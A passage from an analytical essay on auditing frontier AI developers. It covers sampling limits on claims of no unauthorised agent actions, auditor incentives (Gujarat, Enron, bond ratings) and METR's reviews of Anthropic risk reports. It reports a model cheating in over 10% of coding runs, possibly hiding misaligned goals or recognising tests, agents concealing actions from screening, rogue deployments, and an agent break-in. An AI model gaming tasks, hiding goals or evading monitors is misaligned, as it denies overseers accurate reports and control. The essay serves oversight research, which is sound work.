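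Kim and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and call the evidence exploratory. Most tools of this kind have even less evidence behind them. The paper cites an earlier review in which about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

Their definition of "third party" is also loose. It covers anyone outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, which could include an internal auditor from another department.

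### Filling in a form

Companies may soon have to defend claims such as "no unauthorised action occurred". Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) includes a similar claim, that no model attempted subversion during internal deployment, among those a developer should be able to make. An evidence template for the example might look like this. All the entries are invented.

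| Field | Entry | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No unauthorised action occurred in internal use last quarter | A single case would make it false |
| Criterion | Any action outside the agent's written permissions | Harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid don't count |
| Population | 50 million records of agent actions | Even a tiny rate could mean thousands of cases |
| Coverage | All coding agents, but not research agents | The evidence says nothing about research agents |
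| Sampling | 10,000 records, chosen at random by the auditor | The company couldn't pick the records |
| Detection rate | The screening caught 50 of 100 planted cases | About half of real cases may go unnoticed |
| Result | No cases found | This supports a limit on the number of cases, not zero |
| Expiry | When agents gain new permissions or the screening changes | The result may not hold next quarter |

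If the screening is perfect and a fraction p of the records shows an unauthorised action, the chance that a random sample of 10,000 contains none is (1 − p)^10,000. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. A sample with no cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 0.03%.

That sounds reassuring until the auditor looks at the population field. Among 50 million records, 0.03% is about 15,000 unauthorised actions. If the screening catches only half of them, the limit doubles:

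Limit on cases ≈ 3 × population ÷ (sample size × detection rate) = 3 × 50,000,000 ÷ (10,000 × 0.5) = 30,000

The detection rate is an estimate. Catching 50 of 100 planted cases is consistent with a true rate of about 40%, which would raise the limit to 37,500. Real cases may also be harder to spot than planted ones, especially if an agent is trying to hide them.

A bigger sample helps, but it can't realistically show that there are no cases. To rule out even one case with 95% confidence, the auditor would have to check 47.5 million of the 50 million records with perfect screening. If screening catches only half of cases, it would miss a lone case half the time even if the auditor checked every record.

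If the screening is automatic, the company could at least run it on every record. Even if it found nothing, there could be thousands of missed cases, because screening that overlooks one kind of action is likely to overlook it every time. If each case instead had an independent 50% chance of being caught, more than four missed cases would be unlikely. Automatic screening also produces false alarms, and a rate of just 0.1% would give staff 50,000 records to check by hand.

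None of this addresses the coverage field, because no calculation on the coding agents' records can show what the research agents did. An honest claim would be that the auditor found no unauthorised actions in 10,000 random records from coding agents, that up to about 30,000 could remain among those agents' records, and that nobody knows whether the research agents took any.

Of the published forms, STREAM comes closest to including these numbers. It has fields for the number of test items, the uncertainty in the results and whether anyone compared automatic grading with human grading. But it deals with benchmarks, where the tester knows which questions the model answered. Someone auditing records also has to ask what is missing from them. An auditor who thought of this could report it under "limitations" in an Audit Card, but a separate field for coverage would be safer.

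### Objections to standard forms

Filling in forms can turn into box-ticking. Kim and colleagues worry that companies would use their framework for show, and scoring systems for reports can make this easier. Under Staufer and colleagues' rules, a report with no outside review still gets full marks for that item if it discloses and justifies the omission. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of reporting, not of the tests, so a company could fill in every field and still have run a poor test.

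Standard forms can discourage empty answers by asking for details that the auditor can check. A company can answer "Describe your monitoring" with a paragraph of boilerplate, but "How many planted cases did your monitoring catch?" requires a number. The auditor can also choose a few entries without warning and trace them back to the raw records. This makes careless answers risky, but it is less effective against fraud. Volkswagen, which McCaslin and colleagues mention, manipulated the emissions tests themselves, so a form would have recorded the false results.

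It is still unclear whether standard forms improve audits overall. McCaslin and colleagues cite reporting guidelines for clinical trials as a precedent, but accept that not every lesson will carry over to AI.

Companies may also overwhelm auditors with documents. A reviewer who receives 40,000 pages a week before the deadline isn't much better off than one who receives none. Standard forms can make this worse because they take time to fill in, and Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators were already short of time. Staufer and colleagues concede that their checklist would add to the workload, especially for small organisations. Some of the experts they interviewed also said that policymakers mostly read evaluation reports at a high level, so extra detail may not reach the people who act on it.

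This is a good argument for organising the exchange around claims. The company should attach each document to the claim it supports and state in one sentence what the document shows. Documents that support no claim can stay in the inventory, where the auditor can request them. The company can also fill in most of the factual fields before the audit begins, which leaves the auditor more time to check them. STREAM's template is three pages long, which is probably about the most a busy reader will finish.

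The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) states a more basic objection to the focus on documents and access. The paper appeared after leading AI companies had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and it asks how to make sure that the results are useful. In the worked example, for instance, an auditor who has complete access to 50 million records and reads 10,000 of them has evidence about how often something happens, but very little evidence that it never happened.

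Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) makes a related point, that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. Access is still just as important despite the objection, because without it the auditor in the example couldn't draw the sample, plant the test cases or discover that research agents kept no records, and would have to take the company's word for all three. A standard form can't replace that work, but it can require the auditor to record it, so readers can see how much of the claim the work supports.

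## Who chooses, pays and replaces the auditor

An auditor with good access and evidence can still have a reason to keep quiet. In most industries, the company under audit chooses a private auditor, pays the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. *Outsider Oversight* surveyed US audit systems in fields such as finance, health care and environmental protection, and found that whether the auditee pays typically depends on whether the auditor is a private firm or a public agency. AI partly follows the private pattern, since AI evaluators generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

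### Why the usual arrangement rewards leniency

A company that dislikes an audit report can hire a different auditor next year. It can also shop around before the first audit, so a reputation for leniency helps auditors win new clients. If the auditor sells the company consulting services, a harsh report puts that income at risk too.

Some simple algebra shows how these pressures add up. An auditor who has found a problem profits from hiding it if

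k × V > c × L

Here V is the value of the auditor's future business with the company, including other services, and k is how much an honest report raises the chance of losing that business. The chance that someone exposes the omission is c, and L is what the auditor would then lose.

Suppose V is $1 million and k is 0.5, so an honest report costs the auditor $500,000 on average. If the chance of exposure is 2%, exposure has to cost the auditor more than $25 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice. If the chance is 20%, it has to cost more than $2.5 million. These figures are hypothetical, and many auditors would report the problem even at a loss. But a system that relies on auditors to act against their own interests will probably fail some of the time.

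Competition between auditors may make this worse. Short and colleagues cite earlier studies in which auditors were more lenient when they faced more competition or had other profitable services to sell to their clients. Many of the people who want more AI audits also want more firms to offer them, which could make auditors more lenient.

A rule could take away the company's power to replace the auditor (lowering k), ban the sale of other services (lowering V) or require someone to check the auditor's work (raising c). An experiment in India combined the first and third.

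### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different way of running these audits.

Under the usual system, each plant hired an audit firm. The firm's team visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. Under rules that looked strict, audit teams had to recertify every two years, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

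Plants in the usual system reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. The gap suggests that some auditors were not taking all the measurements they reported.

The new system made four changes:

- The researchers picked an auditor for each plant at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
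- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They came unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these re-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

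The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to the new system and 240 stayed in the old one. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants in the old system without warning their auditors.

These re-checks showed that many of the old system's reports were false. For particulate matter, a kind of air pollution that harms health, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the re-checks put the figure at 59%. Auditors had a habit of reporting readings slightly below the limit:

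| Share of particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings in the old system falsely showed that the plant was within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows.

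Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so more honest firms signing up for it can't explain the improvement. Duflo and colleagues cite Bazerman and others, who argue that it is psychologically impossible for auditors to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors became much more accurate when the terms of their work changed, which suggests that the terms were a large part of the problem.

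About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the research centre behind the experiment, puts the fall at 28% and says both air and water pollution fell. But in the original paper, the fall came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few very dirty plants also influenced the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

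The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the worst polluters made most of the cuts in pollution. They also had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% when it exceeded the limit tenfold.

By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The estimate leaves out some of what the plants spent to reduce pollution and relies on uncertain figures for the harm pollution does.

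### What the experiment leaves open

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They doubt that the parts would have worked well alone. Auditors who were paid more but not re-checked could have kept the extra money or passed some of it back to the plant. Auditors who were re-checked but not randomly assigned would still have wanted to please plants that might rehire them. And under random assignment, the old price would not have covered the cost of taking the measurements.

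There are some clues about the separate effects. When the accuracy bonuses began, the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The timing is consistent with the bonuses causing the rise, but the researchers didn't randomise them separately, so something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a re-check.

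The experiment shows that limits on how long an auditor can serve are not enough by themselves. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, and auditors had to be certified and could be struck off. But a plant that has to change auditors can choose another lenient one.

Random assignment also does not stop companies from avoiding the audit. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year. Some had closed or disputed that the rule applied to them, but others apparently chose to risk a penalty. Frontier AI developers can usually decline an outside evaluation without penalty.

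The Gujarat regulator later adopted much of the new system. According to 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the study, the regulator approved changes in 2012, and its revised scheme is dated January 2015. Software now assigns auditors to plants, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the match, and the plants pay a fixed fee. In the experiment, the researchers had raised the money themselves. The statewide version is closer to what an AI regulator could afford, because the auditee still pays but can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee. The experimental results may not fully apply to the statewide version, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the re-checks might eventually collude with the auditors.

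Pollution is also much easier to check than AI risk. A second team can sample the same chimney with the same instruments and measure its emissions fairly accurately. A regulator could pay someone to rerun 20% of an AI evaluator's tests, which would expose invented or careless results. But no instrument can measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, and two evaluators may agree because they made the same mistake. A bonus for agreement could also discourage an evaluator from reporting a danger that everyone else had missed.

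I would expect smaller gains in AI for another reason, which is that Gujarat started from such a low point.

Its auditors were selling reports for less than the measurements cost, so the new system had a lot of fabrication to remove.

### Factory audits and bond ratings

Short and colleagues' study of factory audits indicates how much payment matters when the auditee has less control. The factories supplied international brands, and the auditors looked for problems such as child labour, blocked fire exits and underpayment. One auditing company carried out all 16,795 audits, which covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

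| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team's best-trained member has taken one more course | 0.14 more |
| The team is mixed instead of all male | 7% more |

Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory over time, so lasting differences between factories can't explain these results. They also adjusted for how many audits the factory had already had, which matters because later audits tend to find fewer violations and a returning auditor can only appear at a later audit. The study wasn't an experiment, since the brands nearly always decided who paid, but interviews suggested that the decision didn't depend on a factory's record.

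An 8% difference is far smaller than the effect in Gujarat. One likely reason is that the brands usually decided which factories to audit even when the factories paid. Every audit also came from the same company, so the data don't cover factories that shop for a more lenient auditor. Who pays may matter less than who chooses, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

Bond ratings allow a cleaner comparison. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to charge investors, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. The gap disappeared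 after S&P switched, and S&P's ratings rose mainly for bonds that were likely to bring it higher fees or had lower credit quality.

Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies that support the same conclusion. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of the same companies differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang found that one agency's internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the more business-oriented team that rated them, and that the difference between the two teams' assessments predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the expertise to issue more accurate ratings than it did.

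In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. An issuer could no longer withhold the fee because it disliked the rating, but it could still take its next bond to another agency.

### Enron, other services and long relationships

Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron are the best-known case of an auditor with a large financial stake in keeping its client. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters in early 2001. Enron went bankrupt that December, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. In 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice over the destruction of documents, and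 the firm collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, so it had the kind of client base that DeAngelo thought would keep an auditor honest. One explanation for why this didn't work is that the partners in its Houston office depended on Enron much more than the firm as a whole did.

Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which restricts which other services auditors can sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the idea.

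The evidence for both measures is weaker than the Enron story suggests. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, tested whether companies that bought more services from their auditor were more likely to have to correct their accounts later. They found no consistent link for financial information system design or internal audit work, two of the services that most worried Congress. Companies that bought tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about them. Some other, unspecified services were associated with more corrections.

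Long relationships between companies and audit firms also look fairly harmless. *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports* (Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds, 2002) found lower-quality reports when the auditor had served for two or three years than when it had served for four to eight. Reports were no worse after nine years or more. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years and found no increase with long tenure.

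These studies can't prove that long relationships improve audits. Auditors may drop clients they distrust, and companies with something to hide may change auditors more often, so the companies that keep the same auditor for a long time may be unusually honest. But a first audit of a complicated business is probably weaker than later ones because the auditor is still learning how the business works.

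The results are less reassuring for individual auditors. *Audit Partner Tenure and Audit Quality* (Carey and Simnett, 2006) found that, at Australian companies, partners who had led an audit for more than seven years were less likely to warn that a struggling company might not survive. This fits the 4% drop that Short and colleagues found when an individual returned to a factory. For AI, these findings suggest keeping the same evaluation organisation for several years while changing the people who lead the work. Duflo and colleagues likewise suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive.

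### Other ways to choose and pay AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the auditee but don't recommend one, because there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

An industry-wide levy would be cheap. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 0.01% would raise $1 million, the least that Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate-assurance audit to cost. Control of the fund is the weak point. If an industry body runs it, evaluators still depend on the companies as a group, and because the body answers to its members, it could prefer evaluators who cause little trouble. It would be safer for a regulator or an independent trustee to run it.

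A public body could also assign the auditors, as Gujarat does. But Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants and dozens of audit firms that could do similar work. In frontier AI, by contrast, Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation, and their organisations specialise. Apollo Research mostly tests for deception, for example, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. A purely random draw could therefore pick evaluators who lack expertise in the risk being audited. The public body could instead draw from a shortlist of evaluators qualified for each risk, although officials could then favour or exclude evaluators when writing it.

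Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. However, they only lose up to the limit of the policy. An insurer with a $100 million limit loses the same amount from a $100 million accident as from a $100 billion one. Insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that covers none of the risk has no reason to pay for an audit of it.

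Large customers could also pay for audits, particularly in fields such as health care where a faulty system is expensive. But they would mostly want to know whether the product works for them, rather than whether it harms others. Each customer would also prefer to let another one pay for an audit that benefits them all.

Cooling-off periods deal with auditors' career hopes rather than their fees. Brundage and colleagues want them both for AI company employees who become auditors and for auditors who join AI companies. As with internal auditors, a long wait excludes scarce experts. A short one might do little, especially if a former employee still owns shares in the company.

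### Refusing company money

An evaluator can avoid company fees by relying on donations. METR gets most of its funding from foundations and individual donors, and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. Its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

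METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning that AI companies let it run their models without charge. These can be worth a lot, as the theft of about $600,000 of credits from one METR account showed. But the main problem is probably that only the developer can provide an unreleased model. For a public model, a donor could replace the free tokens by paying the normal rate.

Refusing fees reduces V in the earlier algebra, but not to zero, because evaluators also value future access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could make them lose access.

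Donors can also influence an evaluator. Those who give because they fear a catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming result than by a dull one. This could push an evaluator towards false alarms, which DeAngelo's measure of audit quality doesn't count. Having many donors with different views reduces the risk. METR's supporters include large general foundations, funders focused on AI safety, and the UK AI Security Institute, which is itself an evaluator.

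### A small social circle

Evaluators are tied to developers by more than money. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions remain about the field's independence. Some of these questions concern friendships, marriages and shared beliefs.

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also point to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has long been interested in AI risk.

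One example is METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson told Curi that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. This is a good reason to hire them, but it doesn't show they will be impartial. A strict policy would have investigators disclose close family ties and any jobs or board seats under discussion, and keep them off cases where these ties are strong.

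The two complaints also describe different problems. Ties to a company could make an evaluator reluctant to criticise it, while a shared belief that AI is very dangerous could make the same evaluator too quick to warn of danger. These biases don't reliably cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while being too lenient with one company it considers more responsible than its rivals.

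A shared background also makes evaluators more likely to miss the same problems, even when they are honest. Evaluators with experience in fields such as computer security, medicine or aviation could help, if they can learn enough about AI.

Some of the proposed replacements have worse conflicts. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese developers could review each other's models. A rival would have the expertise, but also a commercial reason to find fault and an interest in learning the other company's secrets. The White House favours letting the industry find ways to police itself. If the objection to METR is that its staff are too close to AI companies, it applies even more strongly to the companies' own employees.

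## Outside reviews of a company's own risk report

In a risk report, a company describes the dangers its models pose and explains why it considers them acceptable. Since 2025, Anthropic has let METR read several of its risk reports, usually in a fuller version than the public gets. METR looks for weaknesses in the company's argument and has published its opinion of the reports.

### What the reviewer saves and inherits

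Anthropic can't publish everything its safety case depends on, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that outsiders can instead see the material in private and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

Starting from the company's own report saves the reviewer a lot of work. METR drafted its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 within two weeks of receiving it. It could not have worked out from scratch in that time how Anthropic trains, monitors and secures its models.

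An outside reviewer of a company's risk report starts from the company's own list of dangers, definitions and choice of evidence. Anthropic's first report divided sabotage by an AI model into nine pathways, such as planting faults in code or poisoning the training data of later models. It did not try to cover other harms, such as helping novices make biological weapons. A reviewer who accepted every step of the report's argument would have agreed only that the sabotage risks it listed were small.

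A good reviewer can challenge a report's framing. METR pointed out that Anthropic had concentrated on how a model might botch safety experiments and paid too little attention to how it might steer researchers towards the wrong ones. Still, omissions from a long, well-organised document are harder to notice than mistakes in it.

METR published four of these reviews between October 2025 and October 2026:

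| Subject | What METR saw beyond the public report | Anthropic's control over the review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (October 2025) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, written answers, one staff interview | Check for confidential information, no changes | Risk is low |
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Redaction and veto, one point reworded | Risk is very low, but several supporting claims are weak |
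| Automated research (May 2026) | Survey questions, internal monitoring results, another draft internal review | Redaction and veto, neither used | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish this |
| Misalignment (October 2026) | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto, neither used | Risk is low, but the methodology is questionable |

### The 2025 pilot

Anthropic argued in its pilot report that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. To check the facts behind these claims, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reproduces the checklist but not Anthropic's answers.

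One assumption was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning trace. Such penalties could teach a model to leave those thoughts out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the trace. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

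METR could not have found this by querying the model, and Anthropic's own staff had not caught it before METR asked. It also affected the verdict. METR's main remaining disagreement was over the possibility that Opus 4 had misaligned goals that never appeared in its trace. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk of sabotage was low.

To check the other answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, who did not substantially contradict the checklist.

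A single interview is weak protection against a false answer. If 5% of the relevant employees know the answer is false and would mention it, one interview has a 5% chance of exposing it, and ten interviews have a chance of about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The chance could be lower if the company can influence who volunteers.

METR acknowledged at the time that it had taken many of Anthropic's statements on trust, and that its practices would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Such a developer could answer the checklist falsely or omit an awkward experiment from both the public and private reports. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, which mattered for judging how capable Opus 4 could be. The pilot is therefore decent evidence that this kind of review can correct an honest company's mistakes,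 but almost no evidence of how it would work with a dishonest company.

METR also reviewed the redactions. It checked whether each one matched Anthropic's stated reason, whether secrecy was worth the loss of transparency, and whether the missing text affected METR's conclusions. It reported that the redactions were small, marked where they occurred, and justified on balance. Without such a review, the public can't tell whether a missing passage contains a trade secret or a weakness in the argument. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added some description of the removed material on differences between models.

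An earlier draft of METR's review contained 6 significant and 17 minor objections, while the published version had 3 and 9. Anthropic's report had improved, but readers saw only METR's assessment of the final version, so they couldn't judge how good Anthropic's unaided reasoning had been. A few METR employees had also commented informally on early drafts of the report, so METR was partly reviewing a text its own staff had influenced.

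### Claude Opus 4.6

For its next review, METR published two assessments, one of the report it first received on 11 February 2026 and one of the version Anthropic had revised by 3 March. The revision resolved two significant objections and six minor ones. METR told readers to rely on the first assessment. Publishing both seems clearly better than the approach in the pilot, because the company still has a reason to fix its report but can't hide the original problems.

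METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* agrees that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but raises two main objections. Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios to show that the model had no dangerous goals, without investigating in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. Anthropic also had little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do.

METR itself had seen Opus 4.6 cheat in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR did not think this showed that the model had a coherent dangerous goal, but it suggested that Anthropic's assessment might have missed other problems. METR was "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment. It recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code from 10% coverage to nearly 100%.

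Anthropic's private answers reassured METR on some points and worried it on others. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded the model for seeking power, and it disclosed that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic manual check of those tasks, which reduced METR's concern. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than the report claimed, which was good news, but METR became slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors.

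METR also wanted more predictions that could turn out to be wrong, for example about which long tasks the model could not complete. This is a wider problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured claims about loss-of-control risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. Without such claims, a reviewer can only say whether the company's judgement seems reasonable.

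Anthropic could veto the whole review, which METR said was because the process was still a pilot. Anthropic did not use the veto, and people would probably have noticed if it had, because METR was free throughout to tell them that a review was under way. METR reworded one minor objection because it revealed too much about how training had changed since the previous model.

### The survey of 16 employees

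METR's next review was the most critical. It covered the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, had a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that AI systems doing research on their own could speed up AI progress, or work on weapons, faster than people could respond.

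Anthropic's models had reached the top of most of its tests for this ability, so the tests could no longer rule it out. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with the survey:

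- The lowest answer available was a chance of under 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% had to choose the same option as one who thought it was 0.1%.
- The survey's title and first line told employees that it would help to rule a danger level in or out, and the crucial question appeared in a table about abilities "we don't expect to see".
- Five of the 16 initially gave an answer that implied more risk. Three thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five to clarify their answers, but not the other 11.
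- METR's own trials with software developers had made it sceptical that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

The first problem alone would be enough to undermine the conclusion. Even if all 16 employees had chosen the lowest option, the survey would have been compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%, including values such as 45% that nobody would call very low.

Following up only the worrying answers creates a subtler bias. Suppose four employees misunderstood the question, and two overstated the model's ability while two understated it. The follow-up would correct only the overstatements, so the results would make the model look safer than the group actually believed, even if nobody was pressured. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

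Anthropic reported that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of them had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic said this person had clearly been answering a different question, yet it had still counted a missing answer as a "no". METR's outside reviewers missed this mistake even though they were suspicious of the follow-ups, and wrote in March that all five had changed their answers to negative ones. The mistake came to light only after more correspondence.

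METR also disagreed with the argument that the survey was meant to support. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but progress could still accelerate enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the overall direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early indicator for other fields without explaining why dangerous abilities should appear there first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to check it.

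METR judged the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish" that the risk was very low. It still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Without this outside evidence, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of its objections as critical, the grade it reserves for faults that change the verdict.

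The overall verdict is therefore a poor guide to the quality of a company's report. Someone who read only that METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion would have missed that Anthropic had reached the right answer without adequate support. Another conclusion with equally weak support could be wrong. And if a company has so far used a model only in-house, where automated AI research would probably begin, there is no record of uneventful public use to offer reassurance.

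METR again wrote two versions of its review. For the second, it assumed that Anthropic would correct its description of the survey, so it dropped one significant objection and one minor one. Most of the others remained, because Anthropic couldn't add finer answer options to a survey that employees had already completed.

### A lighter review in October

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes eight main claims about misalignment, including that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report is 186 pages long and raises the rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, although a model is a questionable choice to judge whether similar models are hiding something.

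METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was smaller than the earlier reviews. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questions the methodology but agrees that the risk is low.

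A review of this kind can find bad reasoning but is much less likely to find false statements. METR had earlier found two errors, one about training pressure and one about the missing survey answer, through exchanges with Anthropic's staff. A reviewer with only the text would probably have accepted both statements.

Anthropic still had a general veto in October, seven months after METR said it wanted to move towards reviews that the company could redact but not block. Jurkovic and colleagues had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced fuller access for METR, and they expected different terms in future. METR used that access to review the August report's section on automated research, and found in November that the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that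 Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR has also tried writing the assessment itself, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on rogue deployments of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR chose the question, gathered the evidence and built the argument, so it didn't inherit a company's framing. The process had four steps:

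1. Each company gave METR access to its internal models, including full reasoning traces, and private information.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a near-final draft a week before publication.

METR shared the draft as a courtesy and made only small edits in response to comments. The companies had no right to approve the public report. By contrast, when METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it let Anthropic edit the summary before signing off on the final text (METR, 2026).

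The rogue deployments that METR considered plausible were small, and the agents could not have made them very hard to stop.

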